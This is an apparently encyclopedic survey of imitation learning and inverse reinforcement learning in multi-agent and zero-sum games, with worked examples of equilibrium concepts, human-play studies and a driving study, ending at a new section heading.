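# Multi-agent imitation and inverse reinforcement learning in non-cooperative and zero-sum games

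## Imitation and reward inference, from one agent to several

Imitation learning trains a program to act from recordings of someone else acting, without a score for how well the program does. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. Researchers first developed both methods for a single decision maker, such as a robot arm or a driver choosing a route. Multi-agent work applies them to recordings of several decision makers who affect one another. It is hardest when their interests conflict, as in poker or when two drivers want the same gap in traffic.

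Imitation and reward inference are appealing in practice because writing a reward function by hand is difficult even for one agent. With several agents, it requires specifying multiple, possibly opposed objectives, while recordings of competent behaviour often already exist, as Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data*.

### A single demonstrator

The usual model of one decision maker is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the reward it collects on average, with rewards $t$ steps away shrunk by a factor $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1:

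$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning takes $r$ as given and searches for a policy of high value. A learner that works from demonstrations does not observe $r$. It has trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions generated by a policy $\pi^E$ that the literature calls the expert. The expert is only the source of the data and need not perform well, and some of the theory holds for an expert of any quality.

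It helps to have one more object in hand before turning to methods. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Value is then a weighted sum, $V^\pi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function, including the unknown true one. This is the reason to match occupancy measures. Dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ also recovers the policy from its occupancy measure, except in states the policy never visits, where the division is 0/0. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) accordingly states that equal occupancy measures force two policies to agree only in the states they visit. This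 restriction matters little with one agent, but it causes most of the difficulty when there is an opponent.

Bergerault and colleagues also sort the methods by whether they fit the expert's policy, reward function, or occupancy measure.

Behavioural cloning fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. When there are few enough states to keep a table, the maximum-likelihood estimate is a ratio of counts, $\hat\pi(a\mid s)=N(s,a)/N(s)$. For a state that never occurs in the data, the usual convention is to choose an action uniformly at random.

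Cloning's known weakness is that errors compound. One wrong action can take the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it errs again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the standard bound that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With a one per cent error rate and 100 steps, the bound allows a mistake at every step, whereas independent errors would total one on average. Their remedy, DAgger, requires an expert who is available during training. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data.

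Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task if cloning uses the logarithmic loss and the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step. Under these conditions, querying the expert brings no general improvement. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), on tasks where the learner cannot see the full state, suggest that the dependence on task length comes more from policy classes that cannot represent the expert than from a shortage of samples. But Foster and colleagues also prove that the quadratic growth is unavoidable for experts who randomise, unless further conditions hold. This exception is a problem for competitive games, where good play often has to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit any fixed sequence.

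Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function to observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that the set is large, which they called degeneracy. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since no behaviour earns more than any other. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that prefers a reward separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives.

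Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the heuristic with a principle. They describe a whole path $\zeta$ by a vector of features $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take the reward of the path to be $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ for unknown weights $\theta$. Among all the distributions over paths whose average features equal the expert's, they choose the one with the most entropy, which adds no preference that the data do not demand. If actions have certain outcomes, the answer is

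$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. Fitting $\theta$ means adjusting the weights until the model's average features agree with the recorded ones.

They tried this on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. Given only the start and end of 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the next-best model gave 77.7. The method predicts routes well, though only slightly better than the best alternative. The result is evidence only about prediction, because nobody could check the inferred weights against what the drivers cared about. For many purposes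 that check is unnecessary. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward.

If the reward is dispensable, why compute it at all? This was the starting point of Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every update, and at the end they deliver a reward, which does not yet tell anyone how to act. Ho and Ermon worked out what policy would result from inferring a reward with some penalty $\psi$ on the choice of reward function and then optimising a policy for it. It is the solution of

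$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi^E}),$$

where $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is and $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of the penalty, acts as a distance between the two occupancy measures. With a constant $\psi$ the two match exactly. The inferred reward then plays the part of a price in an economic model: it is the multiplier attached to each constraint that the learner visit this state and take this action as often as the expert does.

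Exact matching is useless with finite data, because it forbids every action that happens not to appear in the sample. Adversarial imitation therefore uses a softer distance, which comes from a classifier $D$ trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's:

$$\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_{\pi^E}(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

The learner changes its policy until the classifier can no longer tell its behavior from the expert's. Unlike cloning, this procedure has to run the learner's policy in the environment. It also does not recover a reward function. For any fixed policy, the best classifier outputs $\rho_{\pi^E}/(\rho_{\pi^E}+\rho_\pi)$, which is one half everywhere once the learner matches the expert perfectly, whatever the expert wanted. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class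 the method as inverse reinforcement learning.

### Markov games

The taxi model has one decision maker, and its features describe roads and turns but not other drivers. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noted that such models can treat other agents only as part of the environment, so they assume those agents' behaviour is fixed. He proposed Markov games instead. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, trace this framework to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, which defined the first general model of a game that unfolds over time and proved that it has an equilibrium.

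A Markov game has $n$ players who share a state $s$. In each step, every player $i$ picks an action $a_i$. The state and the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determine the distribution of the next state, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and each player's reward, $r_i(s,a)$. Turn-based games fit this definition if players have a single dummy action when it is not their turn. A Markov decision process is a Markov game with $n=1$.

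A joint policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ assigns probabilities to combinations of the players' actions. If the players randomise independently, it splits into a product, $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$, but not every joint policy can be written this way. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing with a traffic light. Half the time the first goes and the second waits, and half the time the reverse happens. If the recordings leave out the light, a programmer who clones each driver separately gets two clones that each go half the time, as the drivers did. But the clones act independently, so they enter the crossing together a quarter of the time, which the drivers never did. The programmer could clone the joint policy instead, but the two cars would then need a shared signal to carry it out.

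Games fall into three cases according to how the players' rewards are related. In a two-player zero-sum game, $r_1=-r_2$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, which formally models a cooperative team. In a general-sum game, the rewards have no fixed relation. Littman's paper deals with the two-player zero-sum case, and *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* extended the framework to two-player general-sum games, where the players may have some reason to cooperate.

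The number of reward functions to infer depends on the type of game. Zero-sum and common-payoff games each have one unknown reward function, and both players' moves are evidence about it. A general-sum game has one for each player. The functions are also larger than in the single-agent case because each depends on every player's action. With two players and ten actions each, a reward function has a hundred entries per state, compared with ten for a single agent.

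Natarajan and colleagues extended inverse reinforcement learning to several agents in 2010, and Reddy and colleagues studied non-cooperative agents in 2012. Theoretical guarantees came later and are still incomplete. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes the theory of multi-agent imitation as relatively underexplored, and notes that most experimental work either makes strong assumptions or is limited to cooperative tasks.

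### Treating the other players as environment

There is an obvious shortcut, and much of the field relies on it somewhere. Fix the other players' policies and the game becomes a Markov decision process for the player who remains. With two players, if the second always follows policy $\nu$, the first faces

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad r_\nu(s,a)=\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

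When the other players' policies are fixed, their choices are one more source of chance, and all of single-agent theory applies. A best response, a policy that maximises one player's reward against those fixed policies, is an optimal policy of this single-agent problem. In a Nash equilibrium every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so each recorded player looks like an optimal single agent, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes of its demonstrator. Bergerault and colleagues note that the standard bounds on how much reward a cloned policy loses also apply, provided that every player follows the learned policies.

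Rock-paper-scissors shows why the proviso matters. Suppose a win scores $+1$, a loss $-1$ and a tie 0, and the recorded opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper earns $+\tfrac14$ per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors $-\tfrac14$. The optimal policy in the induced problem is therefore to play paper every time, and a strong player who has noticed the opponent's habit does so in the recordings. A clone of that player is optimal while the opponent keeps the habit, but loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

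Reward inference also fails here if the analyst treats the opponent as part of the environment. The analyst sees a player who always chooses paper and concludes that this player likes paper. That conclusion fits the data perfectly, but it also predicts that the player would choose paper against an opponent who only plays scissors, which no rational player would do. The inferred reward $r_\nu$ combines the game's payoffs with one opponent's habits, so it is useless once those habits change.

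Recordings of better players do not help, and in this game they make the problem worse. If both players are at equilibrium, each picks all three actions with equal probability, so every action earns 0 against the other player and the reward in the induced problem is flat. Such play is optimal only under single-action rewards that give rock, paper and scissors the same score, so the analyst must conclude that the player does not care what happens. In fact both players care a great deal, and neither can gain by changing actions because the other also cares and plays well. To infer the payoffs from such data, the analyst has to model the opponent as a player with a stake in the outcome.

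The shortcut fails in a third way when the players are still learning during recording, or when the clones keep learning after deployment. Each change in $\nu$ changes $P_\nu$ and $r_\nu$, so each player's problem changes as the others learn. Demonstrations from early and late in learning therefore come from different induced problems, and pooling them as the work of one fixed expert has no clear justification.

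### Predicting play, withstanding opponents, recovering rewards

Learning from recorded games can serve three goals, which papers do not always separate. The first is to predict what the players will do next in situations like the recorded ones. The second is to produce policies that perform well against opponents, including opponents who study the policy for weaknesses. The third is to recover the players' rewards well enough to predict how they would behave if the rules or the opposition changed. The first two goals nearly coincide for a single agent in a fixed environment, where a policy that copies the expert closely also performs about as well as the expert, but they diverge in games.

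A hypothetical archive contains many games of a zero-sum board game between two strong players, White and Black. Early in each game, Black can either play a gambit or enter the main line, which with correct play always follows the same moves to a draw. White has ten legal replies to the gambit, of which one wins for White and nine lose. White knows the winning reply and Black knows that White knows it, so Black never plays the gambit and every game in the archive follows the main line.

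A clone of White trained on this archive predicts every recorded move, and it will predict every move of the next thousand games between the same two players. The pair of clones also matches the experts' occupancy measure exactly, so adversarial imitation would have nothing left to correct. But if a new opponent plays the gambit, the clone picks among the ten replies at random, because the position never occurs in the archive. One reply wins and the other nine lose, so with a win worth $+1$ and a loss $-1$, the clone's expected result is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. The real White would have scored $+1$ by playing the winning reply, which the archive doesn't contain.

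Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, there is a Markov game in which the learned policies stay exploitable by a constant amount, even with unlimited demonstrations and full knowledge of how actions change the state. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often real recordings have this problem. But it does mean that low prediction error alone is no evidence that a policy can withstand an opponent.

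The archive is just as uninformative about rewards. Black avoids the gambit because White has one good answer to it, but the data fit equally well with payoffs under which the gambit loses to every reply, or with payoffs that are all zero. An analyst who concludes that the gambit always loses will predict every recorded game correctly, but will also advise White that any reply to it is fine, when nine in ten replies are not.

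Robust play does not achieve the other two aims either. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random breaks even on average against anyone, but it is a poor forecast of the opponent who plays rock half the time. It is also an equilibrium policy whether the stake is a penny or a thousand pounds, so it does not reveal how much the players care about the outcome.

Knowing a game's rewards is not enough to play it well or to predict a particular player's moves. In chess, the rules define the reward as a win, a draw or a loss, but building a strong player still requires solving the game at least approximately. Even a very strong program cannot necessarily predict which of several sound moves a particular grandmaster will choose in a given game.

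## The equilibrium concepts used to read demonstrations

With a single demonstrator, an analyst need only assume that it maximises its reward. With several, the analyst must also assume how their choices relate to one another, which game theorists call a solution concept. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) argue in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the analyst must know this concept in advance, because the recorded actions do not reveal it. That is roughly right when the payoffs are unknown, since a wrong concept combined with wrong payoffs can fit the same recorded actions. Experimenters who set the payoffs themselves, however, can test the concepts.

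One small game shows how much the choice of concept matters. Two players choose A or B at the same time. If both choose A, player 2 pays player 1 two units. If both choose B, player 2 pays one unit, and if they choose differently nobody pays. Player 1's payoffs are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column, and player 2's payoffs are $-Q$. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to avoid a match. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 chooses A, and $q$ the probability that player 2 does.

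### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Against a player 2 who chooses A with probability $q$, player 1 earns $2q$ on average from A and $1-q$ from B, so A is the better choice whenever $q$ exceeds $\tfrac13$. In a Markov game, the best responses of player $i$ to the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$ are

$$\mathrm{br}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}.$$

If the analyst assumes only that player 1 responds optimally to some belief about player 2's action, seeing player 1 choose A reveals little. If the payoffs are known, the analyst can infer only that player 1 believed player 2 would choose A with probability at least one third. If they are unknown, the analyst cannot separate the influence of player 1's payoffs from that of player 1's beliefs.

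Nash equilibrium removes the beliefs by requiring them to be correct. The players randomise independently, and each policy is a best response to the policies the others actually use:

$$V_i^{\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*}\ \ge\ V_i^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*}\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

No pair of fixed choices satisfies this in the example, because one player would always rather switch. Both players must therefore randomise, which a player will do only when both actions have the same expected payoff. Player 1 is indifferent when $2q=1-q$, which gives $q=\tfrac13$. Player 2 is indifferent when the expected payments $2p$ and $1-p$ are equal, which gives $p=\tfrac13$. The outcome $(A,A)$ then has probability $\tfrac19$ and $(B,B)$ has probability $\tfrac49$, so player 1 receives $2\cdot\tfrac19+\tfrac49=\tfrac23$ on average.

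If the players follow a Nash equilibrium, an analyst can conclude that all the actions a player uses do equally well against the opponent's policy, and that no unused action does better. But the actions a player uses most often don't necessarily offer the larger prizes. Action A offers player 1 the larger prize, yet player 1 chooses it only a third of the time. If the prize rose from 2 to 3, player 1 would choose A only a quarter of the time, because that frequency keeps player 2 indifferent. An analyst who took frequent choice as a sign of preference would wrongly infer that A had become less attractive to player 1.

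### What two-player zero-sum games guarantee

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that for any finite payoff matrix

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\ \mu^\top Q\nu\;=\;\min_\nu\max_\mu\ \mu^\top Q\nu\;=\;v,$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two players' probabilities over their actions. The left side is the most that player 1 can secure when player 2 learns $\mu$ before choosing. In the middle expression the disadvantage falls on player 2, who has to commit first. Since the two are equal, a player loses nothing by letting the opponent know the probabilities, as long as the actual draw stays secret. The number $v$ is the value of the game, here $\tfrac23$.

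The value is also a guarantee. If player 1 chooses A with probability $\tfrac13$, the average payoff is $\tfrac23$ against A and $\tfrac23$ against B, so it is $\tfrac23$ against any opponent, skilled or not. To find such a strategy, one solves a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu,\,v}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\mu(a)Q(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a\mu(a)=1,\quad \mu\ge0.$$

In the example, the constraints are $2p\ge v$ and $1-p\ge v$. The first bound rises with $p$ and the second falls, so $v$ is largest where they cross, at $p=\tfrac13$. Player 2's problem is the dual program, so the minimax theorem follows from linear programming duality.

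Zero-sum games can have many equilibria, but the players do not have to agree on one. Let $(\mu,\nu)$ and $(\mu',\nu')$ both be Nash equilibria, and write $u(\mu,\nu)$ for player 1's expected payoff. Then

$$u(\mu,\nu)\ \ge\ u(\mu',\nu)\ \ge\ u(\mu',\nu')\ \ge\ u(\mu,\nu')\ \ge\ u(\mu,\nu).$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu$ is a best response to $\nu$, and the second because $\nu'$ minimises player 1's payoff against $\mu'$. The other two follow by the same argument with the equilibria exchanged. The chain starts and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal, and every equilibrium therefore has the same value. The equalities also show that $\mu$ does as well against $\nu'$ as the best response $\mu'$ does, and that $\nu'$ holds player 1 to the same payoff against $\mu$ as the best response $\nu$ does. So $\mu$ and $\nu'$ are best responses to each other, and $(\mu,\nu')$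 is also an equilibrium.

This proof does not depend on the game's matrix form, so it also applies to policies in a zero-sum Markov game. In a matrix game the set of equilibria is also convex, because player 1's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that satisfy the linear constraints above at the optimal $v$, player 2's are those that satisfy a matching set of constraints, and any strategy from one set forms an equilibrium with any strategy from the other. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, state that zero-sum Markov games also have a unique value and a convex equilibrium set.

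Because equilibria in zero-sum games are interchangeable, an imitator can learn player 1's policy from one archive and player 2's from another. If both archives record equilibrium play and the copies are exact in every state, the two policies still form an equilibrium. This can fail outside zero-sum games, where a cooperative team whose members each follow a different good plan may do worse than if they all followed either one. Reward inference is also harder in general-sum games. Lin and colleagues point out that an earlier Bayesian method for zero-sum games does not extend to general-sum ones, because with several possible equilibria it is unclear what probability to assign to the observed play. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game is also computationally hard.

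### Correlated equilibrium

The traffic light at the crossing produced a pattern of play that no two independent drivers could. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, covers such cases. A mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\pi$ and privately tells each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_i,a_{-i})\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all } i,\,a_i,\,a_i'.$$

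A traffic light can act as the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who sees green knows that the other driver sees red and so does best to go. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends this concept to Markov games, using a navigation app as an example of a mediator. Here, a deviation is a rule $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ that maps the state and the recommended action to the action the player actually takes. The mediator's policy is a correlated equilibrium if no player can increase their total expected reward by using such a rule while the others follow their recommendations.

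Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. Assuming a correlated equilibrium is therefore weaker than assuming a Nash equilibrium, and the analyst can conclude less from an action, only that it was the best choice given what the recommendation revealed about the other players' actions. The analyst also needs a record of joint actions. However, the conditions are linear in $\pi$, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) uses a similar structure to predict behaviour without knowing the payoffs. It restricts predictions to a convex set defined by the observed play alone. Whatever the true payoffs, no deviation from a prediction in this set gains more than the most profitable deviation from the observed play.

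In the example game, correlation adds nothing. Let $x_{AB}$ be the probability that the mediator recommends A to player 1 and B to player 2, and so on. The four obedience conditions are then

$$x_{AB}\le 2x_{AA}\le x_{BA}\le \tfrac12x_{BB}\le x_{AB}.$$

All four terms must be equal, so $x_{AA}=\tfrac19$, $x_{AB}=x_{BA}=\tfrac29$ and $x_{BB}=\tfrac49$. This is the Nash equilibrium again. Other zero-sum games can have correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoffs, because either player could ignore the mediator and guarantee the game's value on their own.

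### Quantal response equilibrium

Under all these concepts an action that earns slightly less than the best has probability zero, so a single mistake in the recordings contradicts the model. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to allow for errors. In its usual logit form,

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i^\pi(s,a')\big)},$$

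where $Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected return from $a_i$ when everyone, including $i$ later on, plays according to $\pi$. The rationality parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0, where players choose uniformly at random, towards infinity, where they choose only best responses. One way to arrive at this formula, which *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) recalls, is to suppose that noise with a Gumbel distribution disturbs the payoffs as the players perceive them, and that each player picks the action that looks best.

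For the example game the definition becomes two equations that have to hold together:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(3q-1)}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(3p-1)}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and a starting value of $p=0.5$, the second equation gives $q=0.378$, and the first then gives $p=0.533$. Repeating these two steps converges to $p\approx0.522$ and $q\approx0.362$. Player 1 chooses almost evenly between A and B because they earn nearly the same, 0.72 and 0.64. Player 2 favours B because its average payment is 0.48, compared with 1.04 for A. At $\lambda=5$, $p$ and $q$ are 0.39 and 0.30. At $\lambda=10$ they are 0.36 and 0.31, and both approach the Nash value of one third as $\lambda$ grows.

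Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use the fact that in zero-sum matrix games this equilibrium solves a minimax problem of its own,

$$\max_\mu\min_\nu\ \mu^\top Q\nu+\tfrac1\lambda H(\mu)-\tfrac1\lambda H(\nu),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a strategy. The entropy terms make the solution unique even when the game has many Nash equilibria. In general-sum games a quantal response equilibrium always exists, but there may be several.

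The gain for the observer is that frequencies now carry information about how much better one action is than another. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda(3q-1),$$

which is $\lambda$ times the difference between what A and B earn player 1 against player 2's actual play. At the equilibrium above both sides equal about 0.087. Liao and colleagues build their method for recovering payoffs on equations of this kind. But the odds fix only the product of $\lambda$ and the payoffs. As Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, put it, careful players in a low-stakes game behave exactly like careless players in a high-stakes one.

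Copying a quantal response equilibrium is also unsafe if the goal is a strong player. In the example, player 2 loses 0.68 per round on average but would lose only 0.48 by always choosing B. Against an opponent who does so, a perfect clone of player 1 falls well short of the $\tfrac23$ that the Nash strategy guarantees.

### Logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium defines the players' policies only as the solution of a set of equations, which is awkward for a learning algorithm that needs the probability of a recorded joint action for every reward it tries. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a concept that specifies a procedure. In a one-shot game the players start from some joint action and revise in turn. When it is player $i$'s turn, the others' current actions $z_{-i}$ stay in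 place and $i$ draws a new action with probability

$$P_i(a_i\mid z_{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,r_i(a_i,z_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\lambda\,r_i(a',z_{-i})\big)}.$$

The equilibrium is the distribution of joint actions after many rounds. For a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last step and replace $r_i$ with the current reward plus the expected future return, which includes an entropy bonus for $i$'s later choices.

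A quantal responder reacts to the opponent's probabilities, whereas here each player reacts to the opponent's actual action. In the example with $\lambda=1$, player 1 draws A with probability 0.88 if player 2's current action is A, and 0.27 if it is B. Player 2 draws A with probability 0.12 if player 1's current action is A, and 0.73 if it is B. In the long run, player 1 chooses A 52 per cent of the time and player 2 chooses it 41 per cent of the time. Their actions match 79 per cent of the time if player 1 revises last in each round, but 19 per cent if player 2 does. Fixing the order of revision makes the long-run distribution unique, but a different order gives a very different distribution.

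This does not happen when all players share one reward function $r$, because the procedure then settles on joint actions with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(a)}$, whatever order the players revise in. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, there may be no joint distribution that agrees with all the players' revision rules, but they cite results showing that the mismatch becomes small when the rules are learned from a large enough dataset. Those results offer some reassurance about rules fitted to data from a single joint distribution, but less about rules derived from opposed payoffs, as in the example.

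An observer who adopts this concept can read off payoff differences one entry at a time. For example, player 1 gains $\log(0.88/0.12)=2$ by matching an A. This works only if the players responded to each other's actions. If the recordings come from the simultaneous quantal response play computed above, player 1 chooses A just as often whichever action player 2 takes. The observer would then conclude that A is worth 0.087 more than B in both cases, when the true differences are $2$ and $-1$.

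### Players who reason only a few steps

Level-$k$ models, unlike all the equilibrium concepts so far, do not require the players' choices to be consistent with one another. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own.

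Suppose level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Then a level-1 player 1 chooses A, which earns 1 on average compared with 0.5 for B, and a level-1 player 2 chooses B. At level 2 both choose B. At level 3 player 1 still chooses B but player 2 switches to A, and at level 4 both choose A. The pattern repeats from level 5, so deeper reasoning never brings the players to the Nash equilibrium. An observer who sees player 1 choose A cannot tell level 1 from level 4 or 5. The choices also depend on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) notes that almost all the literature assumes uniform play at level 0, but if a level-0 player 2 favoured B strongly enough, a level-1 player 1 would choose B instead of A.

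Quantal level-$k$ models, which go back to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in 1994, replace the best response at each level with a logit response. With $\lambda=1$, player 1 chooses A with probability 0.62 at level 1, 0.53 at level 2 and 0.47 at level 3. For such a low $\lambda$, the sequence in this game converges to the quantal response equilibrium at 0.52, so the equilibrium here describes noisy players who reason without limit.

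### How people play

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled ten laboratory datasets containing 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. It fitted each model on some of the games and scored the model by the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest. In 82 per cent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to an action that at least one participant took, so the paper added a chance of random play to the Nash model. Even with this change, the Nash model did worse than every behavioural model on eight of the ten datasets. The participants in one of the other two datasets were finance and accounting students.

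Quantal response equilibrium had no clear advantage over level-$k$. It predicted better on five datasets but worse on the pooled data. Quantal level-$k$, which combines noise with limited depth, did best on the pooled data, so people seem both to make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lose them more payoff and, separately, to think only a few steps ahead. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 99 per cent interval for the average depth in the cognitive hierarchy model ran from 0.51 to 0.59, well below the 1.5 that earlier researchers had recommended.

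A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. They scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0 per cent and a neural network trained directly on the choices gets 100 per cent. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent, while a model of level-1 players with logit noise and risk aversion scored 82 per cent.

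They then let small neural networks set the depth of reasoning, the noise and the beliefs about the opponent's noise separately for each game, and the score rose to 97 per cent. With the depth fixed at 2 and only the other two varying, the score was still 96 per cent. Most of the missing accuracy therefore came from differences in noise between games, and people were noisier in games that were harder to work out. This is a problem for reward inference because, if $\lambda$ changes from game to game, a value measured in one game cannot safely set the scale of the payoffs in another.

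Both studies examine people's first attempt at a game. In the larger one, participants got no feedback between games and met a new opponent each time. It also covered only types of game with at least one equilibrium in fixed choices, which excludes games like the A-or-B example, where players have to randomise. Experienced players or trained programs may come closer to Nash play, but the laboratory evidence weighs against assuming that ordinary human demonstrators play an exact Nash equilibrium.

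### Estimating depth of reasoning from driving

If people reason to different depths, an analyst can try to estimate the depth along with the reward. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, do this with a quantal level-$k$ model. For a candidate reward, their method computes each player's policy at every level, starting from level-0 players who treat everyone else as a stationary object. It then updates the probability of each level after every recorded action:

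$$P(k\mid\text{actions up to }t)\ \propto\ \pi_i^{k}(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(k\mid\text{actions up to }t-1).$$

Finally, the method adjusts the reward to make the recordings more likely, weighting each level by its probability, and repeats the steps. A single action gives little evidence of a player's level. In the example game with $\lambda=1$ and equal initial odds, seeing player 1 choose A raises the probability that the player is at level 1 rather than level 2 from 0.50 to only 0.54. A driving manoeuvre gives more evidence because it contains many actions.

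Tian and colleagues applied it to recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, using 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. They inferred weights for progress, comfort and safety, then used them to regenerate the test interactions. Their method reproduced drivers' decisions about whether to yield with an accuracy of 0.93. A version that assumed every driver reasons exactly one step ahead scored 0.73, and one that assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance scored 0.60. When the one-step version regenerated one complex merge, both cars tended to yield at first, and the merging car moved over only when its lane was about to end.

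The gap between 0.93 and 0.73 amounts to about three of the 15 test interactions. Neither alternative assumed an equilibrium, so the comparison supports letting depth vary between drivers but does not test it against quantal response equilibrium. Nobody could check the inferred weights against what the drivers wanted, but the method's finding that the car with right of way cared less about safety than the car that had to merge seems plausible. The method also assumes that each driver's depth stays constant throughout an interaction. Tian and colleagues saw signs in the recordings that this is wrong, because drivers seemed to compete to out-think each other for a short time at the start.

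## Matching the experts' payoffs and resisting deviation

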